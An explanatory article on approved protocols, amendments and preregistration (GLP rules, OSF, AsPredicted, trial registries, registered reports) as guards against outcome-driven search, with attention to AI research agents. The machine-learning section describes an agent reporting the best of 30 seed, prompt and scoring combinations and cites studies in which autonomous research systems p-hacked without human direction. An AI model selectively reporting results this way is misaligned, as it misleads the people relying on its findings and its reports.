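# Approved protocols, documented amendments and preregistration for experiments run by AI agents

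## What problem does a plan fixed in advance solve?

A prior commitment is a record of what a study will test, how it will be tested, and how the researchers will judge the result, fixed before anyone knows the results. Science has several versions. Good laboratory practice (GLP), the legal quality rules for non-clinical safety studies submitted to regulators, requires an approved written plan, called the protocol, before a study starts. In preregistration, researchers deposit a time-stamped plan in a registry before collecting or seeing the data. For a registered report, a journal has the plan peer reviewed and provisionally accepts the article before the results exist.

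Approved protocols, documented amendments and preregistration all guard against outcome-driven search, which means trying many designs or analyses and choosing among them by whether they give the wanted result. When the wanted result is statistical significance, this is usually called p-hacking. The problem is old among human researchers, and it also arises with AI research agents, which are systems built on a language model that design, run, analyse or report experiments with little human intervention. These agents can repeat a computational experiment many times at very little cost.

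### The 5% threshold and what repetition does to it

Suppose a company gives a useless drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another. The groups' results will still differ a little because patients differ. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug does nothing. Wasserstein and Lazar give a similar informal definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association approved in 2016. They also warn against a common misreading, which here would be to take the p-value as the probability that the drug is useless. The calculation can't give that probability because it starts by assuming the drug is useless.

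By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If a drug does nothing and the test's assumptions hold, a single test will still give a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty.

If the company runs twenty tests of effects that do not exist, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. A reader who sees only the significant test will think the risk of error was 5%.

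Real analyses rarely give exactly this figure, because their tests are usually correlated. Two mood questionnaires filled in by the same patients, for example, will tend to be wrong together. If the company's twenty tests were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, and the false-positive rate would stay at 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated researchers who measure several outcomes and report whichever is significant. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate rose to roughly 40%, as the formula predicts. The rate fell as the correlation between outcomes increased, but larger samples did not reduce it.

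The figure also depends on what counts as an error. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, puts the rate for ten independent endpoints at about 22%. It counts only errors in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5% chance in each test. The 40% figure also includes false findings of harm, which have another 2.5% chance in each test.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

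This problem can arise without twenty separate outcomes, because every study involves decisions about when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these decisions researcher degrees of freedom. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that some researchers discarded the fastest 2.5% of reaction times as implausible, while others discarded everything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Any of these rules could be reasonable, so researchers can justify whichever one produces a significant result.

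Simmons and colleagues tested how much such choices matter by generating 15,000 random samples containing no effect and counting how often at least one of the available analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average (outcomes correlated at 0.5) | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
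| Whether to control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four of these choices | 60.7% |

The first row again shows the effect of correlation, since three independent tests would have given about 14%. The second row shows a mild form of a practice that gets worse the more often the researcher tests. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group and tests again after each new one, up to 50, finds a significant effect 22% of the time.

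They also ran the exercise on real students. In the short version of their write-up, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth (p = 0.040). Every statement in that version was true. The full version adds that there were 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also checked the results after roughly every ten participants and asked each student about a dozen questions, including their father's age. Without an adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

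### The garden of forking paths

Simmons and colleagues deliberately exploited flexibility in data collection and analysis to produce the false finding that listening to a song made students younger. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the same bias can arise when a researcher performs only one analysis and does not intend to fish for a result.

Let y be the data, T the test, and φ the choices about exclusions, controls and comparisons. A preregistered test is T(y; φ), with φ settled beforehand. Fishing means computing T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reporting the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead run one test but let the data influence which test it is, which they write as T(y; φ(y)).

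A researcher who truthfully reports running only one test can still have an inflated false-positive rate if they chose that test after looking at the data. Suppose a treatment has no effect on men or on women, and a researcher looks at the averages, notices which sex shows the clearer difference, and tests only that one. With a 5% significance threshold and two independent comparisons, the chosen test will be significant 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, almost double the intended rate.

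Real studies have many more than two forks. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. If the predicted pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either analysis would seem natural to a researcher who had that dataset.

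Beall and Tracy, the psychologists whose work Gelman and Loken criticised, had reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They rejected the criticism, replying that they had set out to test exactly that hypothesis on the basis of earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. A pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted the theory, and the theory did not specify which days to compare. Beall and Tracy compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days, while another team, publishing a similar study in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25.

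A p-value describes how often other, unseen datasets would give a result as extreme as the one observed. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to be able to say how they would have analysed those datasets. Gelman and Loken admit that it is odd to criticise people for analyses they never ran, but the oddity comes from the p-value itself. With a plan fixed in advance, researchers can say what they would have done, because the analysis is the same whatever the data turn out to be.

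For the same reason, a stricter threshold cannot simply replace the plan. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and for twenty independent tests it brings the overall false-positive rate back to just under 5%. But it requires knowing how many tests there were. Simmons and colleagues rejected this remedy for undisclosed flexibility because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding, and because the choice of correction would become one more degree of freedom. A plan that lists the tests supplies the number that the correction needs.

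### How much harm it does

How much searching for significant results damages a body of research depends on how often researchers test real effects. A 2020 modelling paper, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, points out that searching also raises the chance of detecting true effects, which partly offsets the extra false positives. When an effect does not exist, researchers who run up to eight studies of the same idea and publish only a significant one will get a significant result about 34% of the time.

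The paper's formula can then give the share of published findings that a well-powered replication would confirm. If half of all tested effects are real and each original study has a 20% chance of detecting a real one, the share falls modestly, from 73% for researchers who run one study to 66% for those who search. If only one effect in ten is real and each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, the share falls from 59% to 26%. The argument for prior commitment is therefore much stronger where most hypotheses are false. A system that proposes hypotheses in bulk is probably closer to the second case, and it can make more than eight attempts.

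### Confirmatory and exploratory work

Looking through data for patterns is still legitimate. This exploratory work finds claims worth testing, while confirmatory work tests a claim fixed in advance. Gelman and Loken say that in their own applied research, the most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time. Without exploration, researchers would have few new claims to confirm. But a p-value from exploratory work doesn't have its ordinary meaning, because the search has already used the data to choose the claim.

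Exploratory work can come first and confirmatory work second. Gelman and Loken describe a case in which the psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with the procedure and analysis fixed beforehand. If their first estimate was right, the repetition had a better than 99% chance of succeeding, but it gave a p-value of 0.59. The idea from the exploratory study was reasonable, but the confirmatory study did not support it. This sequence requires a second sample, which historians of wars and financial crises often cannot gather.

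### The same problem in machine learning

Suppose someone asks an AI research agent whether a new fine-tuning method improves a language model's answers to medical questions, and the method actually does nothing. The agent tries five random seeds (the numbers that set the randomness in training), three prompt wordings and two ways of scoring the answers, then reports the best of the 30 combinations. If the 30 comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The real chance is lower because both scoring methods use the same answers, so the comparisons are not independent. Even with only five independent comparisons, one per seed, the chance would be 23%.

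The bias also occurs without p-values, which many machine-learning papers never report. If the measured improvement varies by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, the best of 30 independent attempts will on average show an improvement of about two points, which looks like progress in a results table.

There are usually far more than 30 possible choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models used in place of human subjects show anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis rule, the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported a consistent human-like bias. Vaccaro also notes that recruiting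 human participants is slow and expensive, which limits how many combinations a researcher can try, whereas another model run takes seconds and costs pennies.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite two studies in which autonomous research systems frequently p-hacked without human direction.

### The parts of a prior commitment

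GLP protocols, preregistrations and registered reports can be compared on five points: what the plan contains, when it is dated, who approves it, how it may be changed, and what happens if someone breaks it.

The plan has to specify the choices that could alter the result. A plan to "test whether the method helps" leaves all of those choices open. The FDA asks drug companies to specify every endpoint, time point, patient population, dose and analysis before choosing a statistical correction. The plan's date also matters, because a plan written after the results does not constrain any of these choices. Thomas and colleagues stress that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist, and a researcher working with a released language model can produce the data first and register the plan afterwards.

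GLP and registered reports both have an approver who can refuse the plan, while an ordinary preregistration only has to be deposited. GLP distinguishes an amendment, an intended change recorded with its reason, date and signature, from a deviation, an unintended departure recorded after it happens. Experiments go wrong in ways that nobody planned for, so some rule for changes is necessary, but a loose one again allows searching through analyses for a favourable result. The FDA warns that extra analyses can recreate this problem unless the company adds them before analysing the data and adjusts for them.

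Consequences for breaking a rule give people a reason to follow it. Simmons and colleagues observed that authors risk nothing by leaving an inconvenient condition out of an article when no rule requires them to disclose it. If a rule requires them to report every condition, the same omission becomes a false statement and can end a career. An AI research agent has no career to lose, so the consequence has to fall on the people who run it or on its results, which a journal or employer can refuse to accept.

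## What does good laboratory practice require before a study starts and when it changes?

The US rules on good laboratory practice came out of a scandal in animal testing. In the 1970s, drug and chemical companies paid Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contract testing firm, to check whether their products were safe. According to an FDA presentation for the Society of Toxicology (2017), clogged water lines in the firm's animal rooms soaked some rats in cold water and left others to die of thirst. FDA audited 867 studies and invalidated 618 (71%) because the data did not match the work done. The scandal cast doubt on the reviews of more than 200 pesticides, and manufacturers had to pay to retest many of them.

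FDA proposed its good laboratory practice rules in November 1976 and made them final in December 1978, as Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 58). They apply to nonclinical laboratory studies, which FDA's *Nonclinical Laboratories Inspected under Good Laboratory Practices* defines as experiments that test a product's safety in animals, plants, microorganisms or parts of them. The scope clause, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 58.1*, covers studies meant to support applications for drugs, medical devices, food and colour additives, biological products and a few other categories. Part 58 does not cover trials in people or basic exploratory work on whether a substance has any use.

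The testing firm's main fault was that its data could not be trusted as a record of what had happened to the animals, which is a different problem from running twenty analyses and reporting one. Most of Part 58 is therefore about keeping records that would let an outsider reconstruct a study. An approved plan is one of those records, because an inspector needs it to tell whether the laboratory departed from it. Any protection the rules give against choosing analyses by their results is largely a by-product of this record-keeping.

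### What the protocol must contain

Section 58.120 requires every study to have an approved written protocol that states its objectives and all its methods. FDA's *Protocol and Conduct*, which compares the US rules with their international counterpart, lists the twelve items a protocol must contain where they apply. Some identify the study: its title and purpose, the substance, the laboratory and the sponsor (the company that commissions the work). Others describe the animals (number, sex, age, weight range, species, strain and supplier), their diet, each dose and how often the laboratory will give it. The protocol must also set out the experimental design, including methods for controlling bias, the type and frequency of every test and measurement, the records the laboratory will keep, and the proposed statistical methods.

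Several of these items rule out choices that inflated the false-positive rates in Simmons and colleagues' simulations. A laboratory that has specified 20 rats per group cannot quietly add ten more when the first 20 show no effect. Listing its measurements in advance also prevents it from quietly dropping those that gave unwanted results.

The list is less specific about how to analyze and interpret measurements than about what to measure. It requires a GLP protocol to state the proposed statistical methods but doesn't specify how much detail to give. A protocol could name the test for comparing average liver weights without saying which animals to exclude. The list also doesn't require a rule for judging the result, such as how large a rise in liver weight would count as harm.

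One commenter wanted FDA to remove even the item on statistics, arguing that laboratories can often choose the right method only after reviewing the data. FDA refused in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the notice that revised Part 58 and answered public comments. The agency accepted that laboratories occasionally have to modify their planned methods, but held that good practice means thinking about the analysis while designing the study, to check that the study can meet its objectives. FDA did not mention in its answer the danger of choosing a method because of the result it gives.

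### Who signs, and when the study starts

The protocol must show the date the sponsor approved it and the dated signature of the study director, the scientist responsible for the whole study. Several commenters objected to this role, and one wanted to reduce it to coordination. FDA kept the director as a single fixed point of responsibility because its inspections had shown that, without one person in charge, staff can receive conflicting instructions and carry out the protocol incorrectly. The director does not have to be an expert in every technique the study uses.

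The director's signature also legally starts the study. FDA added this definition in 1987 after a commenter asked it to define when a study begins and ends. FDA agreed that this could be useful because its rules used different phrases for the important dates in a study. On the day of the signature, the laboratory enters the study on its master schedule, the list of all the GLP studies it runs. The laboratory can revise a draft protocol freely before the signature, but after that it must use the formal procedure to make changes.

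This date guarantees only that the plan came before the data from this study. The laboratory may already have seen how the same substance behaved in exploratory work that the rules do not cover. This is often sensible in toxicology, because nobody can choose reasonable doses without some earlier results. But it means a GLP protocol can be a plan to repeat something the sponsor has already seen turn out well.

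Since 1987 laboratories have also been able to write a single "umbrella" protocol for several substances that go through the same procedure, or for a set of tests of one substance in different species or cell types. One commenter worried that such protocols would be too brief to guarantee anything. FDA replied that an umbrella protocol must still state all the methods, and that the laboratory remains responsible if an inadequate protocol undermines a study.

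### The EPA and OECD versions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own GLP rules for pesticides and for toxic substances. The toxic-substances version, in force in July 2026 according to eCFR's *§ 792.120 Protocol*, follows FDA's closely but requires the protocol to give more reasons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) calls the protocol a study plan. Its member countries accept one another's safety data when laboratories follow its GLP principles.

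| | FDA | EPA (toxic substances) | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Sponsor's approval date and study director's dated signature | Same as FDA | Study director's dated signature; sponsor and laboratory management too where national law requires it |
| Check of the plan by quality assurance staff | None in the protocol section | None in the protocol section | Yes, for compliance with GLP |
| Planned start and end dates | Not listed | Required | Required |
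| Reason for choosing the species or other test system | Not listed | Required | Required where applicable |
| Reason for the route of administration | Not listed | Required | Required where applicable |
| Statistical methods | Required where applicable | Required | Required if the study uses any |
| Unintended departures | No separate provision in the protocol section | No separate provision in the protocol section | Separate provision |

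The extra reasons matter because the choice of animal is a researcher degree of freedom. Under FDA's rule, a company that picked an unusually hardy strain of rat would only have to name the strain in its protocol, while under the EPA and OECD rules it would also have to justify its choice of test system in writing before the study began.

The OECD also requires quality assurance staff, who monitor studies but do not run them, to verify that the plan complies with GLP. This review happens while the plan is still easy to correct. Because it checks only compliance, it can catch a missing dose level or signature, but a well-documented plan for a badly conceived study could still pass.

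### Amendments and deviations

Once the study director has signed the protocol, section 58.120(b) requires the laboratory to document every change and the reason for it. The director must sign and date this record, and the laboratory must keep it with the protocol. EPA's wording is nearly the same. Anyone who opens the file later should find the unaltered original plan with each change attached.

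The sponsor has to approve the original protocol, but section 58.120(b) requires only the director's signature on a change and does not expressly require the director to sign before the laboratory acts on it. An inspector can still tell which came first by comparing the date on the change with the dates in the laboratory's daily records.

The OECD principles have separate rules for amendments and deviations. The study director must justify an amendment and approve it with a dated signature, and it stays with the study plan. The study director, or the principal investigator responsible for that part of the study, must promptly describe, explain, acknowledge and date any deviation, and the record stays with the raw data. FDA uses "deviation" more loosely, for both expected and unexpected departures.

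Suppose a laboratory is testing a new painkiller in rats for 28 days. The protocol calls for 10 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, with blood samples on days 14 and 28. During the first week the rats are drowsy and hardly eat, and the study director suspects that the drug is building up in their bodies. On day 7 she decides to dose every 24 hours from day 8. This change is an amendment to the protocol, so she writes down the old and new intervals, the day the change takes effect and her reason, then signs and dates the record and files it with the protocol.

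On day 14 a technician forgets to take the four-hour sample from one rat and notices two hours later. This is a deviation because it was unintended. The technician records what happened, the director acknowledges and dates the explanation, and the note is filed with the blood data. An amendment deleting the four-hour sample would be wrong because it would present an accident as a decision. If the director later decided to drop the four-hour samples on day 28 for every rat, that would need a second amendment.

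The technician also cannot fix the gap without leaving a record. FDA and EPA require staff to record observations promptly and in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. Anyone who changes an entry must keep the original legible and add the reason, the date and their name. For computerised records, the OECD principles call for a full audit trail that links each change to a person.

The new dosing interval shows why a reader needs the amendment. The original plan would have given each rat 560 mg per kilogram over 28 days, while the amended plan gives 350 mg per kilogram, which is 37.5% less. The director had a good reason for the change, but she made it after seeing how the animals responded, and the lower exposure makes harm harder to detect. A reader told only that the rats received doses of 10 mg per kilogram for 28 days would not know that the interval had changed.

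Deviations usually carry less risk of this kind, because a person who forgets a sample has not chosen which result to lose. Staff can still hide a deliberate choice by calling it an accident. If each lost sample has its own dated note, a reviewer can at least check whether the losses cluster in the high-dose group.

Good records also make it possible to decide which data to exclude without looking at the results. FDA described using equipment logs to find exactly when an instrument had malfunctioned, so that it could disregard the data from that instrument and keep the rest of the study. The psychologists who each chose their own cut-off for reaction times had no comparable record.

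### Quality assurance and the final report

Part 58 requires each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit, which inspects studies and looks for departures that nobody authorised or documented. In the painkiller study, an inspector who compared the protocol with the blood-collection records would find one tube missing. If no note explained it, the inspector would report the problem to the study director and management.

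The unit detects departures but cannot approve them. One commenter wanted to limit the unit's responsibility to departures the laboratory already knew about, but FDA refused because the unit would then no longer be accountable for finding others. FDA also confirmed that a laboratory may respond to something it could not have foreseen, such as a fire, without advance permission.

The inspectors must be independent of the study but can belong to the same laboratory, so a scientist who works on one study may inspect a colleague's. FDA allowed this because many small laboratories could not afford permanent inspectors, and it considered the separation sufficient for people to report candidly. This arrangement seems weaker than an outside check, because colleagues who inspect each other's work have reasons to be lenient.

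FDA also relaxed the inspection timetable in 1987. The original rules required an inspection every three months in studies lasting more than six months. The revised rules let the unit set the schedule, as long as it inspects every study at least once while the work is under way. FDA justified the change by reporting that toxicology testing was of much higher quality than it had envisioned in 1976. That is some evidence that laboratories had become more careful, but it comes from the agency's own inspections and cannot show how much of the improvement the rules caused, or whether laboratories had become less selective in their analyses.

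Under section 58.185, the final report must give the objectives and procedures in the approved protocol, including any changes to the original, so the report on the painkiller would have to disclose the switch from 12 to 24 hours. It must also give the statistical methods used and describe any circumstances that may have affected the quality or integrity of the data. These would include the missed blood sample if it may have had such an effect. The quality assurance unit attaches a statement giving the dates of its inspections and the dates on which it reported its findings. The study is complete when the study director signs and dates the report. Any later correction must be a separate amendment that identifies the altered passage and gives the reason.

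Records are less complete for pathology. A pathologist who examines tissue under a microscope may revise a diagnosis several times, but FDA decided that only the signed and dated final report counts as raw data, not the interim notes. FDA reasoned that a second pathologist can re-examine the tissue and slides, which laboratories must keep. Keeping them allows someone to check the final diagnosis, but it does not preserve the judgements that the first pathologist considered and abandoned.

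### The master schedule

The quality assurance unit keeps the master schedule, which lists each study's substance, type of test, animals or other test system, start date, current status, sponsor and study director. A laboratory may use a code for the sponsor if it gives FDA the name on request. The schedule counts as raw data, so the laboratory must archive copies and let FDA inspect them.

FDA designed the schedule mainly to help managers see whether the laboratory has enough staff and space for the work it has accepted. It refused to let laboratories index the schedule by study number alone because managers also need to see which substances the laboratory will handle and when. Indexing by substance also happens to help anyone looking for selective reporting, since it groups all of a laboratory's studies of one compound together.

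A laboratory has to list each study on its master schedule before anyone knows how the study will end, so an abandoned study still appears there. Suppose a drug damages the liver, and a well-run study has an 80% chance of detecting this. A company that runs one study has a 20% chance of missing the damage. If it orders three independent studies, the chance that at least one misses the damage and can be submitted alone is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The submitted report might look flawless, but if one laboratory ran all three studies, its master schedule would have three entries for the same compound, and an inspector could ask what happened to the other two.

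A laboratory normally takes a study off the active schedule on the day the study director signs the final report. A study that stops halfway never reaches that point, so the laboratory must account for it another way, such as by marking it as discontinued. The laboratory must also keep the records of a study that it terminates early or that the sponsor never submits, although the minimum period for an unsubmitted study is only two years after the work ends.

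The schedule covers only one laboratory, so a company that sends three studies to three laboratories will leave one entry on each list, and Part 58 has no rule for combining the lists. The schedule also omits exploratory work outside GLP. Because it counts whole studies, it can't be used to find repeated analyses within a single study.

### What the rules leave open

Part 58 does not require anyone to publish the protocol. It stays in the laboratory's files, where FDA can inspect it, but outside scientists have no general right to see it. Academic researchers, by contrast, use public registries for preregistration. Under GLP, the pressure to comply comes from FDA, which can refuse to consider studies from a laboratory it has disqualified for breaking the rules.

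The rules don't require anyone to judge whether the study's question is worthwhile either. The protocol must state a purpose, and the item on statistics is meant to make the laboratory consider whether the study can achieve it. But the person who approves the plan for the sponsor works for a company that usually hopes the study will find no harm. The rules also include no check that the people who sign the plan have read it closely, which becomes a larger problem when people approve plans written by AI agents.

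The most important gap for outcome-driven search is that a laboratory may change its plan after seeing the data if it documents the change. In a safety study, the temptation is usually the opposite of p-hacking, because the sponsor would prefer a harmful effect not to be significant. Suppose the planned test finds raised liver enzymes in the high-dose group, with a p-value of 0.03. The study director switches to a test that makes fewer assumptions about the data, obtains 0.08, and records that the measurements were unevenly distributed. If she documents, signs and dates the change and includes it in the final report, she has met the requirements of section 58.120(b). A reviewer can see the change and repeat the original test on the archived data, which is an advantage over an ordinary journal article. However, the reviewer still has to notice the change and be willing to challenge the reason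 for it.

The outcome is less clear if she had tried five other tests first. The definition of raw data covers records of original work needed to reconstruct the final report. The discarded tests, like the pathologist's interim notes, aren't needed for that, so a laboratory could argue that it had no duty to keep records of them. The file would then contain a single well-explained amendment. Leaving out the other tests matters little when a statistician tries a few alternatives in an afternoon, but a great deal when software can run thousands.

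### FDA's unfinished revision

FDA proposed a broad revision of Part 58 in August 2016 (*Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, 2016). The 142-page document would have required a complete "GLP Quality System", with more duties for management and more standard operating procedures (Brennan, *FDA Proposes New Rule to Overhaul Regulations for Nonclinical Studies*, 2016). Pfizer, Novartis and more than 170 others responded with criticisms and requests for clarification (Brennan, *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations*, 2017).

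FDA never finalized its 2016 proposal. In September 2025, its parent department, Health and Human Services, listed a replacement among FDA's long-term actions in the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025). FDA plans to withdraw the 2016 proposal and issue a new one, which would again require a modern quality system and would give people an opportunity for a hearing before FDA disqualifies them. The target date was August 2026, but FDA does not appear to have published the new proposal by early October. Laboratories still work under the existing Part 58. In April 2026, FDA invited comments on Part 58's record-keeping requirements, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks federal notices.

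## How do preregistration and registered reports bind a researcher?

Most academic researchers have no regulator who can inspect their files, so a plan can bind them only if other people can see it. Clinical trials are a mixed case, because the law requires researchers to enter them in a public registry.

### Filing a preregistration

Two of the main registries are OSF, which belongs to the non-profit Center for Open Science, and AsPredicted, which the University of Pennsylvania hosts. OSF held almost 300,000 registrations in 2026, according to the Center's *OSF Changes: A Note to Users*. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, the psychologists who wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, designed AsPredicted, which opened in December 2015. Researchers use it by answering nine questions about their design and analysis (Wharton Credibility Lab, *Making Open Research Easy*).

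Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a short nap improves memory. On AsPredicted, she first states whether she has already collected any data, answering yes, no or "it's complicated", which she must explain. She then gives her question, the outcome and how she will measure it, the groups, the analysis, the rule for excluding people and the sample size. She might write that 120 students will study 40 words, that half will nap for 20 minutes while the others rest, and that she will use a t-test to compare the average number of words each group recalls, excluding anyone who leaves before the memory test.

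When a researcher submits a preregistration form, AsPredicted produces a time-stamped PDF with its own web address. The document stays private until an author publishes it, and after that nobody can modify it (ZBW, *Three in One for Open Science*, 2025).

A researcher who preregisters on OSF chooses one of 11 templates, which range from bare to very thorough according to the Center for Open Science's *Preregistration Essentials*. She then either makes the plan public immediately or embargoes it for up to four years. Every project administrator receives an email and has 48 hours to approve or cancel the registration (OSF help page, *Submit Your Draft Registration*). One objection returns the plan to draft, but if nobody replies, the registration takes effect. The approvers are usually her own co-authors.

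A time-stamped plan does little to bind a researcher if it is vague. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2017), in *How To Properly Preregister A Study*, describe a "preregistration" that was only a dated abstract, and others that left out the sample size, the exclusion rules or the scoring of the main outcome. A plan to exclude anyone who fails two of three comprehension checks is more binding than a plan to exclude "distracted" participants, because the second lets the researcher define distraction later. Simmons and colleagues suggest including whatever would keep a sceptical reader from suspecting that the researcher ran the key analysis in more than one way.

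The three psychologists would leave out everything else, including the literature review, because reviewers can't easily check a long plan against an article. The prediction matters less than the analysis, so a researcher can preregister a question without guessing the answer. The psychologists admit that "AsPlanned" might have been a more accurate name.

A preregistered plan can let the analysis depend on the data if it states in advance how. In *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*, the Center for Open Science recommends a decision tree of if-then rules. The psychologist could write that she will use a t-test if the scores are roughly normally distributed and a rank-based test otherwise. This meets Gelman and Loken's demand because the plan specifies a test for any dataset she might have obtained.

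She can plan early looks at the data in the same way. In the post that launched *AsPredicted*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) give the example of collecting up to 60 people per group in batches of 20 and stopping early if the p-value falls below 0.022. The stricter threshold keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5% across the three looks.

### Changing the plan or ignoring it

OSF lets authors update a registration when something unexpected happens. They must describe the change, give the reason for it and state its likely effect on the study, and an administrator of the registration must approve the update. The help page *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)* includes the example of a team that raised its payment from $20 to $50 gift cards because it could not recruit enough people. An update resembles a GLP amendment, except that the approver belongs to the research team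 and is not accountable to a regulator.

In a less reassuring example on the same page, the researchers planned an analysis of variance, found that their data did not meet its assumptions, and switched to the Kruskal-Wallis test, which makes fewer assumptions. They write in the sample entry that they expect no effect on the results. The study director who changed her test for liver enzymes could have written the same thing. In both cases, readers learn that the test changed, but not whether the researchers would have changed it if they had liked the first result. An if-then rule in the original plan for when to switch tests would have removed that doubt.

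The Center for Open Science also advises authors who have already begun a study to list their changes in a separate document, store it in their OSF project and cite it in the article. They will soon need to store it elsewhere, because OSF will accept no new projects from 16 November 2026 and will make existing ones read-only after 19 February 2027, according to the Center's *OSF transition use cases*. Registrations and embargoes will continue as before. Slides from the Center describe a planned replacement, a structured form in which authors report outcomes against the plan and record deviations.

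Authors can also withdraw a plan. According to the help page *Withdraw a Registration*, this permanently deletes the form and the files but leaves a public page with the title, the authors, the dates and any reason they gave. Readers can still see that a plan existed, but not the details that would show whether the authors withdrew it because of the results.

On AsPredicted, an author can leave a plan private. The psychologist could register five versions of the nap study, run all five, and publish only one that gives a significant result. If naps do nothing, she still has about a 23% chance of getting at least one such result, and the published article would match its preregistration. On OSF, the other four plans would become public within four years unless she withdrew them, and each withdrawal would leave a notice.

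The founders of AsPredicted argue on their blog, Data Colada, that hiding whole studies is nearly impossible to stop but, unlike p-hacking, is not a real problem. For human researchers, the time and money each study takes support this argument. If every study follows its plan and the effect does not exist, a researcher needs twenty studies on average to get one false positive, which could take a psychologist years. The argument is much weaker for AI research agents, which may be able to run twenty computational experiments in an afternoon.

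Suppose the psychologist ignores her registered plan. The nappers recall no more words than the others, but they answer faster, so she writes an article about speed. The Center for Open Science tells authors to report every planned analysis and label the rest as exploratory, but neither registry's procedure includes comparing the article with the plan. She faces no consequence unless a reviewer or reader opens the plan and notices that it was about the number of words.

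An author can follow a preregistered plan and report every result, yet still mislead by emphasis. The Center for Open Science gives the example of a preregistration of 100 tests, five of which turn out significant. An article that reports all 100 but discusses only those five can mislead readers, because chance alone would produce about five significant results.

### The legal duty to register clinical trials

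Researchers who test medicines on people have less choice about whether to register. US law requires them to register most controlled trials of drugs and devices on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also requires registration, so an unregistered trial is hard to publish in a major medical journal.

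The UK first made trial registration a legal requirement on 28 April 2026, according to *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026) from the Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees health research. Under the HRA's *Registering a clinical trial*, the sponsor of a new medicines trial must register it before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. First-stage trials in healthy volunteers automatically receive a deferral until 30 months after they end, and sponsors of other trials can ask for one.

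The UK deadline better prevents outcome-driven search because a trial must be registered before the first participant joins. The American rule allows 21 days after that, which probably makes little difference in a drug trial that lasts a year. The same rule would not constrain an AI research agent, which could finish its experiments before the deadline.

Sponsors can edit a registry entry later, so its value depends on the registry keeping the old versions. The AEA RCT Registry (2025), which the American Economic Association runs for economics experiments, has a public history for each entry that lists every altered field with its value before and after. One entry's history shows that the researchers moved the end of their trial from 24 October to 2 November 2025, and when that change was posted. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a similar history. If a company registered a trial with heart attacks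 as the main outcome and later replaced them with blood pressure, a reader could find the switch and check whether it came after the trial ended.

The penalties are mostly for missing information. FDA first gives the people responsible a chance to correct the record voluntarily. If they do not, it can send a notice of noncompliance, after which they have 30 days to act before further fines become possible. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) put the maximum at $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 for each day a violation continues after those 30 days. By 2024 the daily figure had passed $14,000, according to the University at Buffalo's *ClinicalTrials.gov Registration and Reporting Requirements Summary Table* (2024).

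FDA was slow to use these powers. It sent its first notice in April 2021. CITI Program (2021), a research-training organisation, reported that FDA had still imposed no fines that August. That month, one outside tracker calculated that the government could have collected almost $22 billion. A company that changes its main outcome and records the change on time also seems to break none of these rules, so someone else has to read the history and object.

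### Registered reports

Chris Chambers introduced registered reports at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. The psychologist running the nap study would submit her introduction, hypothesis, method and planned analysis before testing any students. In this first stage, reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it. They might tell her that 60 people per group are too few, or that resting in a bright room is a poor comparison with napping in a dark one. She could still fix either problem, and a GLP compliance check would probably have missed both.

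If the reviewers are satisfied, the journal gives the plan "in-principle acceptance", which guarantees publication whatever the results, as long as she follows the method it describes. She then runs the study and submits the complete article. In the second stage, reviewers check that she kept to the plan. They can reject the article if she did not, but not because the nap made no difference.

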